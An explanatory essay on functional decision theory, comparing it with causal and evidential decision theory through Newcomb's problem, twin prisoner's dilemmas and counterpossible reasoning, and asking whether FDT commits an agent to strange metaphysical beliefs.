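# Acausal trade and Roko's basilisk: does functional decision theory commit an agent to strange metaphysical beliefs?

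## Three decision theories and the charge of strange belief

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function. Other agents may compute the same function, and a forecaster may have worked out its output in advance, so the agent picks the output that would lead to the best combined results everywhere the function is computed. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed FDT in *Functional Decision Theory* as a replacement for causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), the two theories philosophers had mostly debated.

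Critics answer that nobody could reason like this without believing something very odd, such as that a choice made today can alter the past, affect a distant universe, or change a fact of mathematics. Two cases illustrate the objection. Acausal trade is an exchange of benefits between agents who cannot affect each other, each acting on its model of the other. Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future machine that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to build it. Both cases build on a much simpler puzzle about two boxes.

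### Newcomb's problem

Under all three theories an agent maximises expected utility. For each act it could perform, it lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the value of each by its probability, and adds up:

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) × U(o)

Here *a* is the act, *o* runs over the outcomes, and U(o) measures how much the agent wants each one. P(a ↪ o) is the probability of *o* in the picture of the world that the agent constructs when it imagines doing *a*. Yudkowsky and Soares call that picture a hypothetical. The three theories differ only in how they construct the hypothetical, which the hooked arrow represents. This usually makes no difference, because most acts are correlated only with their effects.

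It does make a difference in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor is an agent or process that forecasts a choice and acts on the forecast before the choice is made. Some time ago, the predictor in this problem put the million in the opaque box if and only if it forecast one-boxing, and then it left. Its forecasts have been right 99 percent of the time. Dollars stand in for utility.

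| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An EDT agent chooses the act that would be the best news to learn it had done. Given that it takes one box, the opaque box is 99 percent likely to be full, so it expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that it takes both, the opaque box is 99 percent likely to be empty, so it expects 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. It therefore takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares at one point print $999,000 for the first figure, but their own probabilities give $990,000.) By the same calculation, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 percent.

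A CDT agent chooses the act whose causal consequences are best in expectation. The opaque box is already either full or empty, and nothing the agent does now will change that. Let *q* be the agent's probability that the box is full. Then one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is, as each column of the table shows, so the CDT agent takes both boxes. The predictor nearly always predicts this and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent nearly always gets $1,000.

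Causal decision theorists know this, and most keep their view. They usually reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that a rational person should not envy the prize for being irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that the predictor reacts only to its forecast of the agent's choice, not to how the agent reasons, so any agent can collect the million by predictably taking one box.

An FDT agent chooses the output of its decision function that would lead to the best results wherever anyone computes or predicts that function. To evaluate two-boxing, it considers what the world would look like if its own procedure concluded "two boxes". The predictor, who worked out that conclusion beforehand, would probably have left the opaque box empty. The expected payoff is $11,000 for two-boxing and $990,000 for one-boxing, the same as under EDT, so the agent takes one box. The link between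 choice and forecast is called subjunctive dependence, which means that two systems' behaviour depends on the same function, whether or not either system causes the other. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, describe FDT as a version of CDT in which the agent selects a decision rule instead of an act and traces logical consequences instead of physical ones.

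EDT and FDT agree about the boxes, but they disagree in the smoking lesion, the textbook case. Here smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion makes people love smoking and, 99 percent of the time, also gives them fatal lung cancer; people without the lesion get the cancer 1 percent of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. The EDT agent refrains because learning that it smokes would be terrible news. The CDT agent smokes, and so does the FDT agent, because a lesion neither computes nor models anyone's decision function, and the agent therefore imagines the same risk of cancer either way. Yudkowsky had argued in 2010 that the two problems differ even for a CDT agent, which would accept a binding commitment, before the forecast, to take one box but would refuse one never to smoke, since that would do nothing for its health. Yudkowsky and Soares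 themselves call the smoking lesion problem "badly confused" and advise philosophers to abandon it. If EDT agents all refrain, then smoking and the lesion are not correlated among them, and the statistic they act on is false of their own population.

In *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a book of essays on the subject, Spencer calls the familiar version of the problem fantastical but suggests that realistic versions might arise in monetary policy, first-past-the-post elections and prisoner's dilemmas.

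### Where FDT came from, and who disagrees

FDT has two forerunners from around 2009 and 2010, Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) and Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT). Both belong more to the web forum LessWrong than to academic philosophy. UDT's characteristic idea is that an agent should follow a policy, a rule set in advance for how to act on each possible observation, and should keep following it after learning which observation it got. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, borrows Demski and Garrabrant's summary of the idea, which is to do whatever your earlier self would have committed to do.

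Yudkowsky and Soares named this family of ideas functional decision theory (FDT) in 2017 and gave it a set of equations. They credited several academic philosophers with similar ideas, including David Gauthier and Wolfgang Spohn. A philosophy journal rejected their paper after a round of revisions, and one of the referees, Schwarz, later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He remains one of the most useful critics because he separates his reasons for rejecting the theory from his reasons for rejecting the manuscript. Levinstein and Soares (2020) then presented FDT in a leading journal, the *Journal of Philosophy*. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes it as a theory on which several implementations of one function give identical results "for logical rather than causal reasons".

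Philosophers have no agreed answer to Newcomb's problem. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. Of the 1,071 who answered the question on Newcomb's problem, 31 percent accepted or leaned towards taking one box, 39 percent towards taking two, and 31 percent gave some other answer, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results* (respondents could endorse more than one answer). The other 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough.

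Specialists favour two boxes much more strongly. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a LessWrong post that calls the specialists "astonishingly wrong", reports that 73 percent of decision theorists favoured two boxes and 21 percent favoured one, in a sample of 48. The question covered only the choice of boxes, so the answers don't distinguish followers of FDT from followers of EDT, or show whether the two-boxers think their opponents believe anything peculiar.

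### Five beliefs

The charge of strange metaphysics tends to arrive as a bundle. *Reframing*, which is sympathetic to FDT's advice, wants to keep the advice while shedding "big metaphysical claims about changing the past or alternate realities", and that phrase already contains two accusations. There are at least five beliefs that a critic might pin on an FDT agent:

1. Choices cause events in the past, or in places that no signal from the agent can reach. In Newcomb's problem this would mean that taking one box today put the million there yesterday. Yudkowsky and Soares deny it flatly. Their agent knows that information cannot travel backwards in time, and does not think that any signal passes from its act to the forecast.

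2. Mathematical facts respond to choice. If a function returns "one box" for a certain input, it does so of necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 makes 7336. To weigh up two-boxing, the agent must suppose that the function returns something else, and a conditional with an impossible "if" part is a counterpossible. The polemical *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* asks how other necessary mathematical facts would then differ, and plainly expects no answer.

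3. Facts that the agent has observed are still open. An FDT agent takes one box even when both boxes are transparent and the million is in full view. From the outside it looks as though the agent thinks the contents of the box are still up for decision.

4. Particular unseen agents exist. Defenders of FDT sometimes justify a costly choice by its benefit to a vast number of other versions of the chooser, and *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* objects that there may be no reason to think those other versions exist. Acausal trade calls for a trading partner somewhere, and the basilisk for a machine that nobody has built.

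5. Copies of oneself are oneself. On this view, when an agent expects its duplicate to cooperate, it is really counting its own cooperation twice.

An agent could hold any one of these beliefs and reject the other four, and some are stranger than others. The belief about mathematics would be a plain confusion if anyone seriously held it. The belief about unseen agents is an ordinary empirical claim that might be true and might have evidence to support it. A physicist can think that the universe is big enough to contain duplicates of Earth without taking any position on decision theory.

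Philosophers take seriously the view that a person is identical with their copies, and some people think the whole dispute depends on it. On this diagnosis, as the LessWrong post reports it, one side identifies with its algorithm and the other with its body. The survey doesn't fit this very well. Of the 18 decision theorists who answered the question about personal identity, 67 percent took the psychological view, on which a person is (roughly) the software and not the hardware. But of the 22 decision theorists in the same set of departments who answered on Newcomb's problem, 73 percent favoured taking two boxes. The numbers are tiny, and the post's author allows that the theorists may not have followed their view of identity through, but plenty of people still seem able to think of themselves as software and take both boxes.

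### Believing, supposing and choosing

To judge whether FDT commits an agent to any of the five, we need to separate three things in each case: what the agent must believe as fact, what it only supposes while choosing, and what it should do according to FDT.

In Newcomb's problem, FDT and CDT agents both believe that the opaque box already holds either a million dollars or nothing, that their action will not causally change the contents, and that the predictor is right 99 percent of the time. The FDT agent also needs to believe that the forecast, unlike the lesion in the smoking lesion problem, depends on the same function as its choice. This belief about the predictor could be false. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for discovering such dependencies from observation, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

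The agent can suppose things it doesn't believe. While considering two-boxing, it imagines that its function outputs "two boxes" and that the opaque box is probably empty. It then discards this hypothetical and takes one box. "Hypotheticals are not themselves beliefs", Yudkowsky and Soares write, comparing them to notes on scratch paper. They also decline to take a position on what computations and other logical objects ultimately are.

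A CDT agent needs the same allowance. Suppose that the predictor is perfect and that a CDT agent has taken both boxes and left with $1,000. If asked what would have happened had it taken only one box, the agent will say that it would have left with nothing. It is imagining a case in which a perfect predictor makes a mistake, but it does not believe that perfect predictors make mistakes.

Advice can be terrible even when the beliefs behind it are all true, so what FDT tells the agent to do is a separate question from what the agent believes. Most academic criticism of FDT is about its advice. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek lists two challenges to FDT: it has very counterintuitive results, and it needs a theory of counterpossibles that nobody has. For the counterintuitive results he cites Schwarz and Will MacAskill, whose *A Critique of Functional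 Decision Theory* began as an attempt to understand why the rationality community and academic decision theorists disagree. Schwarz calls several of FDT's recommendations "insane", but he does not say the agent is wrong about its situation. In the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, he grants that the agent knows the million is there because it can see it. He objects that FDT treats this knowledge as irrelevant.

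The line between believing and supposing is less clear for conditionals. An FDT agent that has just collected its million will sincerely say that if it had taken both boxes, the opaque box would probably have been empty, so it does believe that conditional. Schwarz thinks that such conditionals are false on the most natural reading. If a predictor who has been wrong before has left the opaque box empty, he says, you would get an empty box if you took just that one, yet Yudkowsky and Soares seem committed to saying that you would find a million in it. He concedes that a second reading, on which we reason back from the choice to the forecast, can become available when the predictor is very reliable. He advised Yudkowsky and Soares to stop making claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently, and to have the agent suppose only that FDT gives a different output. An agent built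 this way would choose exactly as before without holding the disputed conditional, though it would still have to suppose something mathematically impossible.

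## Twin prisoners: does the reasoning imply remote causation?

The predictor in Newcomb's problem acted some time ago, so the suspicious influence there seems to run into the past. In the twin prisoner's dilemma it seems to run into the next room. Yudkowsky and Soares open their paper with this case. An agent and its psychological twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. Each cares only about its own payoff. These are the agent's:

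| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The numbers match those in Newcomb's problem, with "the twin cooperates" in place of "the opaque box is full". The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure.

The CDT agent reasons that its choice can't affect the twin in the other room. Let *q* be the probability it assigns to the twin cooperating. Whatever *q* is, defecting is worth $1,000 more than cooperating, like taking both boxes, so the agent defects. The twin reasons the same way, and each leaves with $1,000.

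The EDT agent treats its own choice as evidence about the twin's. If it learned that it had cooperated, it would conclude that the twin had cooperated too, and it would expect $1,000,000. If it learned that it had defected, it would expect $1,000. It therefore cooperates. The same reasoning favors cooperation whenever the probability that the twins' choices match is above 50.05 percent, which was also the threshold for the predictor's accuracy.

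The FDT agent asks how the reasoning now going on in both rooms should end. If the reasoning ends in "cooperate", both agents cooperate and the FDT agent gets $1,000,000. If it ends in "defect", both defect and the FDT agent gets $1,000. The agent prefers the million, so it concludes "cooperate".

That calculation counts only the agent's own million dollars, not the twin's. The agent needs neither affection for the twin nor a belief that the two are one person. Schwarz, who thinks cooperating is irrational for a selfish agent, points out that altruism could also lead to cooperation. In his version, twins who both stay silent get a year in prison each, and twins who both confess get five. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten years. If each twin cares about the other's sentence as much as its own, each wants to minimize the total. When the other twin stays silent,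 the total is two years if the agent stays silent and ten if it confesses. When the other twin confesses, the total is ten either way. Silence is therefore never worse, so a CDT agent with these preferences can stay silent, whereas an FDT agent stays silent even if it cares only about its own sentence.

The twin case is also a cleaner test than Newcomb's problem, where a CDT agent might get the million in two ways that would not make it cooperate with a twin. If the predictor works by simulating people, the agent might suspect that it is the simulation, in which case its choice would cause the million to go into the box. The same suspicion gives a selfish twin no reason to cooperate, because it gets an extra $1,000 by defecting whichever twin it is. A CDT agent might also choose a policy instead of an act, and judge the policy by its physical effects, including its effect on the forecast.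 MacDermott and colleagues find that such an agent takes one box but still defects against its twin. Of the six theories they compare, only the two that trace physical causes lead to defection. So FDT agents cooperate because of how FDT treats the link between the twins, not because they choose policies instead of acts.

### Calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the simplest form of subjunctive dependence with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Someone who reads 7336 off one can be fairly sure that the other shows the same, although nothing passes between them. A cosmic ray might have hit a circuit, but this small chance of error weakens the inference only a little.

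Any two calculators on Earth share a good deal of history, and that common cause might explain why they agree. So Yudkowsky and Soares put the calculators on different sides of the universe. Anyone who found such a pair might conclude that humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently. Laws of nature or mathematical structures might then explain the agreement, and the relationship would not have to be causal.

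The example shows convincingly that two systems can agree reliably without affecting each other and without a shared history. But a CDT agent can accept this, and can infer one calculator's output from the other's just as an FDT agent would. CDT and FDT disagree only when one of the "calculators" is the agent itself, deciding what to output.

Coincidences don't count as subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris instead would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

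Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. Their example is a scribe in Paris who writes down whatever her calculator shows. What she writes depends causally on the display, and they say it also depends on it subjunctively, because she would have written something else if the display had been different. This stretches the term, since the scribe is copying rather than adding, so she and the calculator are hardly computing the same function. FDT does need the wider sense, because an agent that imagines a different output must also imagine its ordinary effects, such as a hand pressing a different button. But in the wider sense, "subjunctive dependence" means little more than that one thing would have been different if another had been. FDT's distinctive claim is that events can also depend in this way on the output of a function.

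### What the agent believes about the other room

An agent can consider a hypothetical without believing it will happen, so a CDT agent and an FDT agent can have the same beliefs about the twin case but construct different hypotheticals. Both believe that the twins are reasoning the same way in separate rooms, that no signal passes between them, and that they will make the same choice. The FDT agent constructs one hypothetical in which both twins cooperate and another in which both defect. The CDT agent constructs one in which it cooperates and another in which it defects, and its twin cooperates with the same probability *q* in each. If it expects both twins to defect, *q* is close to zero, and it probably gets nothing in the hypothetical where it cooperates. When it chooses, it therefore gives weight to an outcome in which the twins choose differently, even though it doesn't believe they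 will.

Inferring an agent's beliefs from its choices is risky, as the Death in Damascus story shows. Death, a perfect predictor, tells a man in Damascus that he will come for him tomorrow. Death's appointment book already lists the city where the man will be. The man can stay or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, and he values survival at $1,000,000. He knows he will die wherever he goes. But if he follows CDT, he compares the cities by holding Death's location fixed and varying only his own, so one of them always seems to give him at least an even chance of survival. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that he would refuse to pay $1 for a truly random coin that would give him a real 50 percent chance of escape.

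The man does not expect to outwit Death, though an observer might conclude from his choice that he does. Schwarz says that most causal decision theorists would deny that their theory goes wrong in cases like this. Even if they are right about the coin, the man's choice is a poor guide to his beliefs, just as an FDT agent's decision to cooperate is a poor guide to its beliefs.

An FDT agent also doesn't need a view about what a function is, since Yudkowsky and Soares are agnostic about that. They explain in a footnote that their only reason for speaking of a function that both twins implement is to keep the exposition simple. They could have said instead that the twins depend on each other. Someone could follow FDT whether they think numbers exist outside space and time or are a useful fiction.

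This agnosticism doesn't extend to whether two agents are running the same function, because the agent's choice depends on that. The question is easy to answer for exact copies and gets harder as the twins become less alike. Levinstein and Soares describe the twin as running "a close approximation" of the agent's algorithm. They admit that a full statement of FDT would need an account of similarity between algorithms, which they leave for later.

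Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to one person at different times. Getting fit is worth $1,000,000 to an agent and takes a few dozen trips to the gym, while skipping a trip is worth $1,000. The CDT agent skips, because going today will not make it go next week. The FDT agent goes, because it reasons that next week's decision will be just like today's, so if it goes today it will go then too. Many people reason in much the same way when they buy a gym membership. Yudkowsky and Soares add the condition that there are no relevant differences between the two decisions. An agent could easily be wrong about that, but it would be making an ordinary mistake about its own habits.

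### Does the agent control its twin?

Levinstein and Soares write of "control", a stronger word than "dependence". They say the agent controls the output of its algorithm because it is free to cooperate or defect. Since the twin runs the same algorithm, they conclude that the agent also controls the twin's output.

This argument is strongest when the twins are deterministic computer programs. Suppose two exact copies of a program run light years apart on identical inputs. Each will have chosen long before any signal from the other could arrive, yet if one types a nonsense word, the other types the same word. Even if the program were offered a fortune to make the two screens differ, it would fail, however long it thought or however arbitrarily it chose. Only two of the four cells in the payoff table can therefore happen. A program that reasons "whatever my twin does, I get $1,000 more by defecting"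 is comparing outcomes that will never occur. Its choice determines whether it gets a million dollars or a thousand.

The program's choice and its twin's both already followed from their code and input. Compatibilists, who think that free choice and determinism can both be real, say that the program still chooses. If they are right, a sceptic cannot show that the twin's choice is beyond the program's control merely by pointing out that it was bound to happen.

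The argument also applies to the past. Suppose the engineer made the copy on Monday and the program makes its choice on Friday. On Monday there was already a fact about what the code would do with Friday's input. The program's choice determines that fact in the same sense in which it determines what the program does on Friday, but it does not change the fact, which was the same all along.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar reply to the accusation that FDT agents are deluded about causality. A deterministic agent can perform only one act, just as a function has only one output for a given input. A CDT agent still imagines several acts and picks the one that has the best imagined outcome. They argue that any principled objection to controlling a function's output would also apply to a CDT agent's control over its own act.

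This works well against a critic who objects only that the output was inevitable, but less well against one who thinks moving your own arm is different from having a twin who moves theirs. A causal decision theorist can also defend the two cells that never occur. Schwarz denies that a CDT agent has to imagine its act changing while its decision function stays the same. When the agent considers taking one box, it imagines that its function outputs "take one box". In the twin case, it could imagine being a slightly different program from its twin. It knows that it isn't, but every agent that deliberates imagines doing things it won't do.

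"Control" here means more than correlation. In the smoking lesion problem, a person who gave up smoking on a whim would be no less likely to have the lesion. But identical programs given identical inputs will make the same choice, whatever the reason for it, because both have the same reason.

Levinstein and Soares reject EDT over a correlation that falls short of this. A homeowner has heard a rumour that the house has termites, which would cost $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor sends a letter saying that she sent it if and only if either there are no termites and the owner will pay her $1,000, or there are termites and the owner will not pay. Among people who receive the letter, those who pay have no termites, so an EDT agent pays. But houses get termites equally often whether or not their owners pay, so an FDT agent does not pay.

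The agent's "control" over its twin also lacks much of what we expect from causal control. If a technician forces one machine to press "defect", the other machine's choice doesn't change. The relation is also symmetrical, since the twin could equally be said to control the agent. MacDermott and colleagues draw an arrow from the agent's policy to the twin's because they model the situation from the agent's point of view, and they mention that one could draw arrows in both directions.

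The agent also cannot use its twin to send a message. Suppose a coin lands heads in one room and the program there types "heads" to report it. Unless a coin also landed heads in the other room, the two programs have different inputs, and nothing guarantees that they will type the same thing. The program can get its twin to type only what the twin already had reason to type. This does not allow faster-than-light communication or conflict with physics.

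A reader's comment under Schwarz's post mentions an older name for the relation, "quasi-causation", which the philosopher John Leslie used in a 1991 paper. In Leslie's example, if you have a perfect clone and you kill a bird with a stone, you ensure that your clone kills one too. "Ensure" seems about right, because the agent's choice guarantees the twin's choice without producing it. A causal decision theorist can accept the guarantee and still say that it is irrelevant to what the agent should do. The EDT agent cooperates because of the correlation alone. The usual complaint about it, which comes from Lewis, is that it manages the news, not that it believes in remote causes.

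### Is FDT just CDT with odd causal beliefs?

A critic could grant all this and still suspect that an FDT agent is a CDT agent with peculiar ideas about what causes what. The formulas do look alike. In the twin case the agent observes nothing that bears on its choice, so they reduce to:

CDT: choose the *a* that maximises E[V | do(Act = a)]

FDT: choose the *a* that maximises E[V | do(F = a)]

V is the value of the outcome, E is the expected value, and F is the output of the agent's decision function. The *do* operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represents causes as arrows in a graph. The operator sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it, and leaves everything else unchanged.

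MacDermott and colleagues draw both graphs for twins with identical source code. In the CDT agent's graph, the code is a common cause of the two agents' policies, and each policy leads to an act. Setting the agent's act to "cooperate" does not affect the twin's act. In the FDT agent's graph, the twin's policy is downstream of the agent's, so setting the agent's policy to "cooperate" makes both cooperate.

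The graphs differ because a change in a program's policy can mean two things. The code could compile differently on this one machine, which would affect only this machine, or it could compile differently wherever it exists, which would affect the twin as well. MacDermott and colleagues say that an FDT agent intervenes on an abstract "logical" variable, and they call the resulting graph a logical-causal model.

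An FDT agent and a CDT agent have the same beliefs about physical causes. MacDermott and colleagues explain that one could, in principle, measure what a CDT agent needs to know with a randomised trial that assigns acts to similar agents from outside and records the payoffs. If a researcher did this to one twin in each of many pairs, the assignments would have no effect on the other twins. Both agents would predict this with equal confidence. But the FDT agent would deny that the result was relevant to its choice, because a twin that acts on a researcher's instructions isn't acting on the output of its decision function.

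Nobody knows how to run a similar trial for a logical variable. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this is an open problem, and MacDermott and colleagues call it FDT's "epistemic problem". It is a more serious objection than the charge that FDT agents believe in remote causes. The right graph is obvious enough for exact copies, but in most other cases the agent has to rely on intuition about which systems share its function.

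They also suggest avoiding the problem by using a version of EDT that chooses whole policies without first updating on its observations. This agent needs only ordinary statistics. It cooperates with its twin, and it seems to disagree with an FDT agent only about problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined, such as the smoking lesion. If that is right, an agent can follow nearly all of FDT's advice without any logical causes in its model of the world.

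On a formulation of CDT popular in the philosophical literature, an agent evaluates an act by asking what would happen if it performed that act. Much of the FDT paper reads as if FDT agents ask the same question but give unusual answers, such as "if I cooperated, my twin would cooperate". On this reading, Schwarz says, FDT is a special case of CDT and not an alternative to it. "Causal" would then be a poor name for CDT, since the answers would not have to track causes.

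But Schwarz then shows that FDT as a whole can't be understood in this way. An FDT agent that has received a blackmail letter refuses to pay because, when it supposes that it refuses, it imagines that the blackmailer foresaw this and never sent the letter. In that imagined case there is no demand, so the agent never refuses anything. Since "if I refused, I would refuse" is trivially true, the agent can't be imagining what would happen if it refused. In other passages, Yudkowsky and Soares tell the agent to suppose something about the output of FDT instead of its own act, and Schwarz wants them to keep this version.

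The difference is easy to miss in the twin case, because an agent whose function returns "cooperate" does cooperate. That may be why an agent that cooperates with its twin looks so much like a CDT agent that believes its action affects what the twin does in the next room.

### Reasoning backwards from the choice

"If I had defected, my twin would have defected too" can be true in ordinary English, for example when read as a backtracking conditional. The speaker supposes that something happened, works back to what must have led to it, and then works forward again. A sailor might say that if the barometer had been falling, a storm would have been on its way, without thinking that barometers cause storms. The second reading that Schwarz allows in Newcomb's problem is of this kind, and he credits the philosopher Terry Horgan with pointing it out.

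Exact copies suit this reading even better. If this program had defected, its code would have had to be different, and since the twin has the same code, the twin would have defected too. The only causal link between the two is the engineer who made the copy. On the more usual reading, the speaker keeps everything up to the moment of choice the same and changes only the act, so the twin still does whatever it was going to do. English allows both readings, and the language alone doesn't determine which should guide a decision.

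Wolfgang Spohn tried to reach a similar conclusion from within causal decision theory. Unlike Horgan, whose point is about what a conditional can mean, Spohn argued in a 2012 paper that causal decision theorists should take one box. MacDermott and colleagues see some similarity between his proposal and a variant of FDT in which the agent takes its observations into account and treats its decision as logically affecting its decision rule. Agents that follow this variant take one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperate with their twins. If Spohn is right, taking one box doesn't show that an agent has given up CDT, let alone that it believes in backward causation.

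But backtracking doesn't fully account for FDT. In the smoking lesion, someone who backtracks would reason that if they smoked, they would probably have the lesion, and would treat this as a reason to refrain. The FDT agent smokes, because it traces its choice back only to its decision function, and from there to any other place where that function is at work. Someone who backtracks from "defect" also imagines that both machines contained different code, which is possible, whereas the FDT agent imagines that the same code gave a different answer to the same input.

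## A predictor that runs different code: reasoning from impossible suppositions

FDT applies easily to twins with identical code, because their shared function returns the same output in both rooms. Most predictors, however, don't share the agent's code. Yudkowsky and Soares allow the predictor in Newcomb's problem to use a mental model, notes or a computer simulation, any of which could be accurate without containing any of the agent's code.

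Suppose the agent is a program, and the predictor is another program that reads the agent's source code without running it. The predictor determines that the agent picks the larger of two expected payoffs, works out which is larger, and prints "one box". Call the agent's function F and the predictor's function G. Given this agent and this problem, both return "one box", and both results are mathematical facts. To evaluate two-boxing, the FDT agent has to suppose that F returns "two boxes" and ask what G would have returned. If G would still have returned "one box", the agent should take both boxes and collect $1,001,000. If G would have changed too, the opaque box would be empty. The choice therefore depends on how one mathematical fact would differ if another did, even though neither fact could have been different.

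Yudkowsky and Soares first write this step with an operator they call *true*:

Choose the *a* that maximises E[V | true(F = a)]

The operator takes a mathematical statement and revises the agent's probabilities to describe a situation in which the statement holds. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they don't know how to define it. Their final formula instead uses Pearl's *do* operator and a graph of which logical facts depend on which. An agent can follow that formula, but whoever draws the graph must first decide whether G depends on F.

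They consider this difficulty technical rather than philosophical. An FDT agent only needs to know how this predictor's forecast would change, so it can do without a general theory of what would follow from a false theorem. People seem to handle such questions well enough when they notice that someone is predicting them. But they may answer them by imagining something possible, such as being a different sort of person.

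### Supposing a different function

Agents can run different functions, so an agent could ask "what if I used a different function?" without supposing anything impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant of FDT in which the agent asks this question. The agent's actual function, *d*, goes through a list of other functions, calculates how well the agent would do with each, and imitates the best one.

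In Newcomb's problem, however, the predictor studied *d*. If the agent imagines running a two-boxing function while the prediction about *d* stays the same, two-boxing earns $1,000 more than one-boxing, as it does for a CDT agent. To avoid this, the agent must return to the impossible supposition and imagine that anyone predicting *d* predicts as if *d* behaved like the substitute.

The argument works only if the agent imagines switching functions after the predictor has finished. If the agent had been a two-boxer all along, the predictor would have studied a two-boxer and left the opaque box empty, and no mathematical truth would be different. Schwarz asks why an FDT agent shouldn't suppose that it is the kind of agent who takes two boxes, which is an ordinary possibility. He presumes Yudkowsky and Soares have a reason for keeping the agent certain that it follows FDT, but says they don't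 give one.

According to Kocurek, "if my decision algorithm returned 'two boxes'" is ambiguous in the same way as "if the president were taller", which could be about the current president or about the country having elected someone else. The supposition can be about the particular function the agent actually runs (the *de re* reading), which makes it impossible, or about whichever function the agent would be running (the *de dicto* reading), which makes it possible. Kocurek argues that the *de dicto* reading is enough to give FDT's usual advice in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus.

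It also suits people better, since hardly anyone knows which function describes their own decision-making. The two readings coincide only for an agent that is certain it would run the same function whatever that function returned. Kocurek allows that a person might become certain of this after years of therapy or a series of brain scans. A program that can read its own source code is more likely to have that certainty, and FDT grew out of work on such programs.

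For most agents, then, the impossible supposition is optional. But an agent that imagines being a different kind of agent still has to decide what else would be different. To get FDT's advice in both Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, the agent must suppose that the predictor's forecast would change with its own algorithm but the lesion would not. Kocurek justifies this on the grounds that the algorithm neither causes nor explains the lesion. That is plausible, but the agent has to know it before it supposes anything.

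### What would follow from a false theorem?

An agent that knows its own code can't use this escape, and Schwarz doubts that anyone has a workable account of what it should do instead. Mathematicians do suppose impossible things, usually to refute them. For example, they prove that there is no largest prime by supposing that there is one and deriving a contradiction. In such proofs, whatever follows from the supposition counts as what would be true if the supposition were. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. So if F actually returns "one box", then by this standard, if it returned "two boxes", the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

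The agent could refuse to draw all these conclusions, but then its probabilities would break the ordinary rules, which require an agent that is certain of some premises to be certain of whatever they entail. The agent presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, since otherwise it couldn't add up its payoffs. Basic arithmetic entails that F returns "one box", yet the agent is supposing that it doesn't. Schwarz notes that this undermines Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that FDT satisfies a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives the rule of maximising expected utility from simpler constraints on preference and belief. The theorem assumes that an agent's probabilities remain coherent when it supposes something.

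It is also unclear what the agent should hold fixed. Someone who supposes that a match was struck at noon can leave the morning as it was, but a claim about what a function returns has no date or place, so there is no obvious "rest of the world" to leave alone. For example, it is unclear whether F would still give its usual answer in the next problem if it gave a different answer in this one. If it would not, Schwarz points out, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

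*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* takes the same worry further. When MacAskill tries to imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, he arrives at one where mathematics and the laws of nature have both broken down, leaving no atoms, no electrons and nothing of value. An agent can't choose between boxes by comparing such worlds.

People sometimes reason from impossible suppositions without any of this happening. Computers check whether a large number is prime by putting it through random tests, each of which catches a non-prime at least three times out of four. A non-prime has less than one chance in a trillion of passing twenty. So when a number has passed twenty, "if this number weren't prime, it would almost certainly have failed by now" is an excellent reason to think it is prime, even though the supposition is impossible if the number is prime. Nobody goes on to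 infer unrelated absurdities from it. But we know how non-primes behave in these tests because there are plenty of them to study. An agent could similarly learn from other agents whose functions do return "two boxes", although it would then be relying on the *de dicto* reading.

Another reply is based on logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about mathematical statements that have definite answers. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An agent that hasn't finished deliberating is in a similar position with respect to F. Logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, answers much of the worry about coherence. Its probabilities keep many of the good properties of ordinary ones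 without requiring the agent to be certain of everything its knowledge entails.

So far, though, logical induction has produced something closer to EDT than to FDT. It can give the probability that G returns "two boxes" given that F does, but this only shows how strongly one answer is evidence for the other, not that G depends on F. It also helps only while the agent is uncertain what F returns. Once the agent has worked out that F returns "one box", it needs a way to suppose that F returns "two boxes", which it knows to be false. Yudkowsky and Soares say they have no definition of conditional probability that works with false mathematical statements.

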